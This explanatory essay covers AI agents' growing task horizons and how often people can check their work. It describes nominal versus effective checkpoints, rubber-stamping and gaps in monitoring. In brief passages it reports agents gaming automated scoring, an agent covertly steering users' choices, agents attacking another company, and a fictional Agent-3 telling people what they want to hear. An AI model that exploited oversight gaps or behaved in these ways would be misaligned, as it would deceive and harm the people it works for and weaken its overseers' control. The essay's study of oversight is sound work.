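# Longer autonomous AI tasks and how often humans can check the work

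## What task horizons measure and why human checkpoints matter

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. A coding agent reads files, runs commands, checks the results and chooses its next step, and it can take hundreds of such steps before handing over any work. The best agents of late 2026 complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete has been doubling every few months. Their human supervisors' reading speed is not increasing at that rate, which raises the question of how often a person can inspect and correct an agent's work, and how often is enough.

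A checkpoint is a point at which a person sees an agent's work and can stop, correct or redirect it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a password-reset page to a website. Under synchronous approval, the agent stops before a consequential step, such as altering a table in the customer database, and waits for the developer to approve or reject it. Under asynchronous review, the agent carries on, and the developer reads the log or the finished code later, perhaps the next morning, when the agent may already be working on something else. The work an agent does between one checkpoint and the next is an unsupervised stretch, which here might be a handful of commands under synchronous approval or the whole feature under asynchronous review.

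Some people expect agents to work for longer between human checks as they improve. Others want to keep the same review points however good agents get, and a third group would have people monitor and intervene instead of approving steps. All three groups have to account for the time horizon, a measurement that is easy to misread.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

The 50% time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR used human time, according to its announcement of the same name (2025), because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. The time a human expert needed for a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

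*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure, which begins with timing people on the tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It gives them much the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it is a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

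A long task also has to be a single task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR means something more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

To test an agent, METR connects a model to tools, tunes the setup on a small development set, and does six independent runs of each task in a separate test set. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model may process. A program scores the result. Agents sometimes pass the scoring without doing the task, so METR searches the runs for such tricks, with software and by hand, and several human reviewers check whatever the search finds.

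For each agent this yields a cloud of successes and failures, spread out by how long the tasks take a human. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve through the cloud, with human time on a logarithmic scale:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, and b sets how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer. H is the 50% horizon: at t = H the exponent is zero and p is one half. Take an agent whose horizon is one hour and, to keep the sums easy, let b = 1. The curve gives it a 73% chance on a half-hour task and a 27% chance on a two-hour task. (METR also reads off the point where the curve passes 80%, which is always a shorter task.)

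When a model's predicted success rate is 50%, it may succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon estimate also depends on which curve is fitted to the results. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives to the logistic fit would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

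### From a few seconds to a work week

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of a few seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, reached about 50 minutes in METR's first published figures. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The results, published as *Time Horizon 1.1*, show how fast horizons are growing and how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks.

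| Model | Horizon on the original 170 tasks | Horizon on the 228 tasks of version 1.1 | Confidence interval on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

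Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) gave this figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, two days after METR corrected a mistake in its fitting. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take it literally, understandably, given its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 rose from 24 hours in January to over 100 by March.

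The interval had become so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Estimating the task length at which success drops to 50% requires many longer tasks that the agent mostly fails. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on just five of those, and none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, leaving only five that it could not. When METR added an early version of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite.

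METR answered on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of public models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do jobs that would take a person roughly a working week, and credits the figure to the news site The Information. If a working week is 40 hours, that falls between Cotra's two forecasts, though on a different set of tasks.

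The newer suite has tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, and more open-ended work that no program can mark right or wrong. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says the researchers found none of the designs useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those two results are a little hard to reconcile, but either way the models are weaker here than at coding. They also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Human checkpoints matter for this kind of work because an automatic test cannot replace the person who reviews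 it.

How fast is the horizon growing? METR has given several answers over the years, depending on the stretch of time and the tasks:

- From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every 196 days, or a little under seven months.
- Counting only models since 2023, version 1.1 put the doubling time at 131 days, where the original tasks had given 165.
- Counting only models since 2024, version 1.1 put it at 89 days.
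- The November 2026 update has it at about 3.6 months, or some 110 days.

These differences compound over time. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a bit more than three in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. A rough check supports the faster rate. Going from about an hour in March 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026 takes a little over five doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.8 months. The two estimates come from different suites, so this is weak evidence.

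The growth rate of task horizons looks more reliable than the estimates of their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different ways of handling human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but changed the horizons a good deal more. Other critics doubt that either number carries over to ordinary work.

### What a horizon is not

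A task horizon is measured in human-equivalent hours, the time a skilled person would take to do the work. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) described the horizon of AI agents as the amount of "serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate". People mistake this for run time, the time the agent itself spends working, which is usually much shorter. METR has tried more than once to prevent this confusion. It does not publish exact run times, since they vary with the provider and the setup, but agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and look fewer things up. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours, so a developer who checked every evening would have a week's worth of human work to review each time.

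METR's tasks come with everything needed to do them, so the right human comparison is a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who had worked on the same code for years would often need much less time. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons there were quite different in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

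The horizon also does not measure how long an agent can safely be left alone. At its 50% horizon, an agent is as likely to fail as to succeed, which is already a poor basis for leaving it unsupervised. The more serious problem is that METR scores success, and a task can succeed and still be unsafe. The password-reset agent might fail harmlessly by producing a page that does not load, which the developer deletes, or it might pass every test and leave the reset codes where any visitor can read them. A horizon, whether one hour or one week, does not distinguish these cases. To do that, one has to ask how much harm a mistake does and how long the harm continues before somebody fixes it.

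### Low stakes and the speed of correction

A developer could skip checking the work midway, wait for the finished page, and throw it away if it is bad. That plan is sensible for a good deal of work, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has described a condition under which something like it is safe. He calls a situation low-stakes if nobody needs to care much about any small number of the AI's decisions. Only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. The system will make mistakes, but people see them, training corrects them, and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable.

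Christiano also states this mathematically. Suppose the system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can lose compared with the best alternative, assuming everything afterwards goes well. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions that pass before what people learn from one of them can reach the system through training. The goal is for the total loss, measured against a system that does what people want, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Quadrupling T only doubles this bound, so the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. But the guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before correction arrives, is small compared with everything at stake.

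That argument is about retraining a model, whereas a checkpoint corrects one piece of work and leaves the model unchanged. The product ρk is still a useful way to think about checkpoints if k is the number of actions between reviews and ρ is the most damage any one of them can do. Suppose the password-reset agent works on a separate copy of the code, where the developer can undo any change in a minute at most. Then 200 changes between reviews put a little over three hours at risk, which is low enough that the developer can wait until the next morning to read the code. If the same agent has write access to the live customer database and there is no backup, a single command can destroy records permanently. Even a review straight after each command can't make ρk small in that case, because ρ alone is too big. The developer has to approve the command before it runs or remove the agent's access.

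So the safety argument depends on how quickly humans can correct the agent as well as how well it behaves. If agents work five times as fast and people check as often as before, k rises fivefold. Greater reliability lowers the expected damage by making bad decisions rarer, but it does not limit the worst-case damage from one bad stretch. If people respond to a more reliable agent by giving it more access, ρ rises too.

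Christiano points out that low stakes do not make an AI harmless. Even if every big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, things can go badly wrong if people do not understand what the AI is doing, because each piece looks fine to them. A checkpoint therefore depends on whether the person can tell good work from bad when they look at it. A developer who accepts 4,000 lines of new code ten minutes after opening them has technically reviewed the agent's work, but if the reset codes are still exposed, the unsupervised stretch has not really ended.

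## How to count human checkpoints in an agent's work

Suppose the developer with the password-reset page now asks the agent to rebuild the website's whole account system, which would take a skilled person 40 hours. The agent finishes in five hours and makes 3,000 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. The developer checks the work four times, including once at the end. How closely is the developer supervising the agent?

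Checkpoint density is the number of checkpoints per unit of agent work, so it depends on the unit. Four checkpoints in five hours come to 0.8 per hour of run time, one per 750 actions, or one per 10 human-equivalent hours. At each checkpoint, the developer has more than a day of a person's work to review, even though the rate per hour of run time makes the checking sound fairly frequent.

Suppose a faster model does the same job, in the same steps, in two and a half hours, and the developer again looks four times. Density per run hour doubles to 1.6, though the developer has checked as much as before. If the task grows tenfold and the developer still looks four times, each look covers 100 human-equivalent hours, or two and a half working weeks.

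One can also count checkpoints per consequential action, meaning an action whose effects are serious or hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about a million tool calls by agents built on the company's Claude models and estimates that about 0.8% are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, the 3,000 calls include 24 irreversible ones, and four checkpoints can cover at most one in six of them.

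| | Original run | Faster model | Task ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent hours | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Run time | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 50 hours |
| Tool calls | 3,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Checkpoints | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Density per run hour | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Density per action | 1 in 750 | 1 in 750 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Density per human-equivalent hour | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
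| Density per irreversible action | at most 1 in 6 | at most 1 in 6 | at most 1 in 60 |

(The last column assumes that everything except the number of checkpoints grows in proportion.)

These densities are averages, so they can hide a long gap. If all four of the developer's looks had come in the first half hour, while the agent was settling on a plan, every density in the table would be the same, but the remaining 2,700 actions, or 36 human-equivalent hours, would have been one unsupervised stretch. A density is therefore much more informative when reported with the longest unsupervised stretch.

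### Choosing a unit

Run time helps in planning a supervisor's day because it predicts how often the agent will interrupt, but it is a poor measure of how much work goes unseen. Anthropic times each turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops. It calls this measure an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because better models do the same work faster. The company also sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, which would shorten the turns without anyone checking more of the work.

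Elapsed time can also overstate how much work an agent has done. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code records by Jellyfish, one agent had been running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Jellyfish therefore counts active minutes separately from elapsed minutes. It measures supervision as the percentage of a turn's time in which a person is involved, which falls as turns get longer even if people give each turn the same amount of attention. Ten minutes of attention is 50% of a 20-minute turn but about 3% of a five-hour one.

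Counting actions avoids the problem of speed and directly gives k, the number of decisions between corrections in the low-stakes argument. Pan and colleagues used this unit in a study of 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened (cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). But actions differ in size. One action might read a file, and another might run a script that edits 10,000 customer records. An agent that bundles its commands into scripts will also take fewer actions, and so seem more closely supervised.

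Human-equivalent hours are the natural unit for tracking the growth of time horizons, because METR measures horizons in them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closest to publishing a checkpoint count in this unit. It sorts the tasks that the company's researchers give to agents by how long a person would need, and reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, keeps the estimated human time, the agent's run time and the number of agents running at once as separate measures, which seems right. The unit's weakness is that the hours are estimates, because nobody times a person on real work. If rebuilding the account system would take a person 20 hours rather than the estimated 40, its checkpoint density per human-equivalent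 hour is twice the calculated figure.

Consequential actions are the unit most closely tied to damage. If 24 of an agent's 3,000 actions are irreversible and randomly placed, and a checkpoint comes after every 750 actions, there is about a 3% chance that any of the four checkpoints falls just before an irreversible action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly ties the points where people intervene to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well a supervisor can rescue a failing agent, puts a checkpoint before every irreversible action, though its supervisor is another AI and may step in only once per run. But somebody has to decide beforehand which actions count, and no list of irreversible actions would include an ordinary file edit, even though one such edit might leave the reset codes where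 any visitor can read them.

Some published figures use the share of all agent activity that people review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from OpenAI's disclosures that only 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs went to human reviewers. OpenAI also reports human interventions in over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. These figures are compatible because the first counts runs that an automated monitor escalated to safety staff, while the second counts interventions by researchers steering their own agents. Pistillo and colleagues complain that AI companies disclose such information voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own metrics, and this evidence supports their complaint.

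READY, a method also described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, starts from a reliability target and works out how much human review is needed to reach it. Two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of the work to reach the same 76% target. So even a well-chosen checkpoint density does not show whether there was enough checking, because that depends on the agent and on what happens at each checkpoint.

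### Nominal and effective checkpoints

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a typical review, in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records a decision and resumes. All of that can happen without the reviewer learning anything, in which case the checkpoint is nominal, though it still appears in the record and counts towards checkpoint density. An effective checkpoint needs a person who sees the relevant evidence, has time to judge it, and can still change the outcome.

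These conditions overlap with the philosophical account of oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). In that account, an overseer must have the power to make a difference, know enough about the situation, have self-control (which includes being able to keep paying attention), and have fitting intentions. This excludes mere observers and people with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The requirement about intentions matters because a developer with plenty of time and evidence may still approve the work without scrutiny to meet a launch the next day.

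The developer's four checkpoints might have gone like this. At the first, the developer read the agent's plan and changed it. At the second, the agent requested permission to alter the customer database and showed a one-line summary of the change, without the command itself. The third was a 900-line edit, which the developer approved in four seconds. At the fourth, the developer read the finished code carefully and found a mistake in the email that tells customers about their new accounts, but the agent had already sent it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes a case like that last one as notification rather than control. The nominal density is one per 10 human-equivalent hours. Only the first checkpoint was fully effective, which makes the effective density one per 40. (The fourth was still useful for the code, if not for the email, so a checkpoint can be effective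 for some of the work it covers and not for the rest.)

### Measuring the quality of a checkpoint

Time per review is the easiest thing to measure, and it is somewhat informative. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that passed all the checks the participants were given. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Confidence was much less useful, since in 79% of the misses people rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

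A short review can still be a good one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A single threshold in minutes would therefore be a mistake, except to rule out absurd cases, such as four seconds for 900 lines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for patterns instead. Reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant are a warning sign, as are reviews that do not get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex.

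The share of requests that people refuse or change helps show whether they can affect the outcome. If a reviewer has approved 500 requests in a row, nobody knows whether a refusal would work, so it might be worth refusing one to test whether the agent stops. The share is hard to interpret without knowing how good the work was, because a 1% refusal rate could come from an excellent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped reading. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so better work probably explains at least part of the fall.

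Planting errors gets around this, since whoever planted them knows how many there are to find. It is also the most direct test of whether reviewers see and use the relevant evidence. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the people, and the share of flawed proposals that people override. They propose the second measure in response to evidence of rubber-stamping, citing a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. They know of no AI company that has published such a test of its human reviewers.

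In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Multiplying the developer's four checkpoints by that rate gives a crude estimate of about 1.6 effective checkpoints, or one per 25 human-equivalent hours. But the rate varied from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so the result depends heavily on which errors are planted. A reliable estimate also takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 64%.

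People also behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well they review. Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planted errors, point out that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that any measure can stop being informative once people aim for it. For example, a reviewer judged on minutes spent can leave the review window open while doing something else.

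Real errors provide a check on the results from artificial ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record which AI outputs turn out to have defects, when each defect was found, and how much human review the output had received. If carefully reviewed code has as many faults in production as similar code that nobody read, the reviews are catching few faults. The code has to be similar because people may save careful reviews for the hardest work. This method is slow and misses defects that nobody finds. It also requires agreement on what a review is, since one company might count a quick glance and another only a detailed audit.

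### What logs can and cannot show

The harness, the software that runs an agent's loop and can hold its approval checkpoints, can record each tool call, each approval request, and how long the answer took. These records are enough to calculate a nominal checkpoint density per action or per run hour, but not to tell whether anybody was thinking. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did something beyond the required check, such as running an example, which a log would have recorded. In only 35 did those extra checks produce evidence that could reveal the defect. People who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing than those who didn't (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading, so judging oversight by keystrokes would have made the better reviewers look less active.

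Logs from a model's provider also have limits. Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff check the results later, so it undercounts human oversight. For agents that customers build themselves, it cannot reliably link separate requests into one session. Its classifier also sometimes takes text that a person wrote as a sign that the person is supervising, which makes oversight look more frequent than it is.

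It makes sense to count the times an agent stops to consult a person separately from the times a person interrupts it. The agent's own stops depend on it recognising that it needs help, so an agent that has confidently misunderstood the task will not stop to discuss it. In Anthropic's data, agents stop themselves to consult a person more often than people interrupt them, but not all of these stops are checkpoints. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation, and 12% were to request missing passwords or access. Not every human interruption is a correction either, since 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

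Parallel agents complicate the count further. More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week, according to Johnston and colleagues. If the developer supervises three agents like the one in the example, each log still shows four checkpoints in five hours, but the developer has twelve reviews to do. If the developer has an hour for them, each review gets five minutes instead of fifteen. None of the three logs would show that the reviews got shorter, so the developer's reviews need a separate log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists ways such systems fail, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

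Sub-agents, which an agent launches to do parts of its task, can distort the figures even more. Suppose the developer's agent makes only 60 of the 3,000 calls itself and leaves the rest to ten sub-agents. A log of the main agent alone shows one checkpoint per 15 actions, but there is still only one per 750 across the whole job. If the sub-agents work at the same time and finish in half an hour, there are eight checkpoints per hour of clock time but still only 0.8 per hour of agent time. At each checkpoint, the developer may be seeing the main agent's summary of work the sub-agents did.

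## The view that checkpoints will thin out as horizons grow

The developer rebuilding the website's account system checked a 40-hour job four times. Some forecasters expect such jobs to become many times longer within a year or two, while people check each one about as many times as now, or fewer. They have three reasons, and rebutting one doesn't necessarily rebut the others. Tasks may grow faster than the number of checks, waiting for a person may delay the work too much as agents speed up, and people may stop checking an agent that keeps succeeding.

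### Longer tasks, same number of checks

METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies that tasks lengthen tenfold a year. If that continues and people check once per task, the work between checks also lengthens tenfold a year. The developer's 40-hour job becomes a 400-hour job after one year and a 4,000-hour job, about two years of a person's work, after two. Keeping each unsupervised stretch to ten hours would take 40 checks for the 400-hour job and 400 for the 4,000-hour job.

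The argument holds even if the number of checks rises, as long as it rises more slowly than task length. If it grows with the square root of task length, the 400-hour job gets about 13 checks and the 4,000-hour job gets 40. The unsupervised stretch between checks still grows from ten hours to about 32, and then to 100.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined what longer AI tasks might be like for the people checking the work. Their story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of its agents to build the next. They reasoned that if horizons kept growing at an accelerating rate, then by March 2027 agents could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a skilled human years.

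A month later in the story, *AI 2027* says, "What Agent-3 does in a day takes humans several days to double-check." If "several" means three, a person checking full-time would get through a third of the work. OpenBrain therefore has weaker models monitor Agent-3, and people read only a small fraction of its output. By June the researchers wake each morning to another week of progress. By September each copy of Agent-4 thinks about 50 times as fast as a human, so it can do ten working weeks of thinking while its supervisor sleeps for eight hours.

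Human checking at OpenBrain declines without anyone having to decide to reduce it. The researchers work longer hours, in shifts around the clock, but by September they can barely follow what the agents are doing.

### The price of a pause

A company could make its agents wait until somebody has caught up, but competition might discourage it from doing so. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI seizing power, because organisations that rely on machines will outcompete those that rely on people. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at "a significant competitive disadvantage", and perhaps to become uncompetitive. They describe incentives rather than predict dates, and they assume that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions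 than people.

To see how the pressure builds, suppose that each of the developer's four checkpoints makes the agent wait half an hour.

| Agent's speed compared with a person | Time for the 40-hour job without waiting | Time with four half-hour waits | How much longer the waits make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 5 hours | 7 hours | 1.4 times |
| 16 times | 2 hours 30 min | 4 hours 30 min | 1.8 times |
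| 50 times | 48 min | 2 hours 48 min | 3.5 times |

A customer might not notice the difference between five hours and seven. But at 50 times human speed, a rival who never waits could finish three such jobs before the developer finishes one. However fast the agent gets, the developer's job can't take less than the two hours of waiting. (Computer scientists know this kind of limit as Amdahl's law.)

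METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI progress over the previous year had been about twice as fast as in the year before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the continuing acceleration. Progress depends on computing power as well as labour, and discoveries get harder once the easy ones are gone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, therefore estimates that AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by something like ten to have this effect. The estimate is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally put the multiplier at about twelve.

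Cotra imagines a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. If someone outside takes a day to approve a plan, the people inside wait ten. In reality, the researchers don't read any faster, so unless they spend more of their day reading, each piece of work gets about a tenth of the attention it used to.

One weakness in the economic argument is that computers can do other work while a task is paused. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments in August 2026, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI says more work on other models offset about 85% of that fall. The pressure to drop pauses should therefore be strongest where finishing first matters, as in a race between AI companies, and fairly mild for a backlog of bug fixes. Even in that race, OpenAI paused reinforcement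 learning on its latest models for two weeks shortly before it restricted Astra, though only after its own agents attacked another company, Hugging Face.

Human attention is harder to replace than computing time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two safeguards for a coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The second has the worse outcome because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous action. With 500 requests in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has less than a minute for each. This result comes from a model rather than an experiment on people, but if it is right, companies have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to cut routine checkpoints.

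### Trust after a run of successes

People may stop checking even when they have no rival to worry about. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that most people will at first be reluctant to let an agent buy things without oversight, but that automatic small purchases will become normal over the next few years as agents "become more reliable and build up trust". Later in the story, OpenBrain's staff likewise grow less sceptical of Agent-3's advice on company strategy as it builds up a strong record on short-term decisions.

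This view is partly sensible, since checking takes time and effort, and a good record is evidence that a system can be trusted. But Agent-3's successes on short-term decisions don't show whether anyone should trust it with decisions whose effects are hard to judge. It is less useful for those because it still tends to tell people what they want to hear.

Even after watching 100 jobs go well, the developer can conclude only that the true failure rate is below about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. That limit applies only to similar jobs, so it doesn't cover one that is ten times longer.

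Mitchell and colleagues describe the shortcuts that experienced developers already take with coding agents. The developers treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and they assume that code which passes its tests is correct. In both cases a person still checks something, so the number of checkpoints may not fall, but the person is checking the plan or the test results instead of the work itself. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can become overloaded long before any particular failure gets through, so there may be no accident to make people more careful again.

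### Forecasts, plans and their assumptions

*AI 2027* is the most detailed of these forecasts, which makes it less likely to be right in every detail. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, acknowledges this trade-off and argues that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. The "several days to double-check" is therefore an educated guess about a fictional company.

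The same group has kept revising its dates. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace of progress at about 70–90% of the pace in the story. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were much more alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

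One definition of a superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, an AI that would make a company prefer having only AI researchers to having the best human researchers and no AI. A company with such an AI might still do better by keeping some people to check its work.

These forecasts also depend less on time horizons than they used to. According to the August update, nobody knows what horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had shown that changing one assumption, about whether horizon growth accelerates, could move the arrival of the automated coder in the group's model from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model's date of around 2032 came before METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, and now looks rather late.

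*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios more broadly for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. That is a fair criticism of a forecast that runs for decades, but it matters less for one about 2027, given how progress went in 2026.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

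OpenAI says the researcher will work "under human supervision", but that could mean a person reads every experiment or only a monthly summary. For now, people at the company set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. These checkpoints are important but few compared with the amount of work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A person who spent two hours a day on review would have about 39 minutes for each agent-workday.

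Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an outside estimate by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's own automation data, that Claude will be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research could be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. The estimate assumes that the recent trend continues. If it does, the AI would choose its tasks as well as do longer ones, and people would lose the checkpoint that comes from assigning the task.

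### Thinning as a danger and as a goal

Most of the people who make this forecast don't want it to come true. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a way for the US and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment could be permanent and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

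*Agent-Native Applications*, by contrast, recommends letting routine work proceed without review within preset limits, because too much oversight wastes the time that delegation was supposed to save. OpenAI is somewhere in between. It hopes automated research will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but admits it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules, Kahn reports.

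People who welcome the thinning of checkpoints and those who fear it are mostly talking about different checkpoints. Someone can want fewer approvals of file edits and still want humans to decide what a company's AI research is for. The behavioural argument should worry anyone who holds both views, because the trust an agent earns on file edits may extend to decisions about research.

### Why people might keep checking

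Whether checkpoints thin out depends on how many checks people choose to make per task. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists the amount of autonomy people will grant AI among its open questions, which seems right. So far, longer tasks have also needed more human help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found agents need significant steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks, and that by November they were finishing only 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. But people step in partly because agents get stuck or make mistakes. Better agents will need less of this help, so this argument against thinner checkpoints will probably get weaker with each new model.

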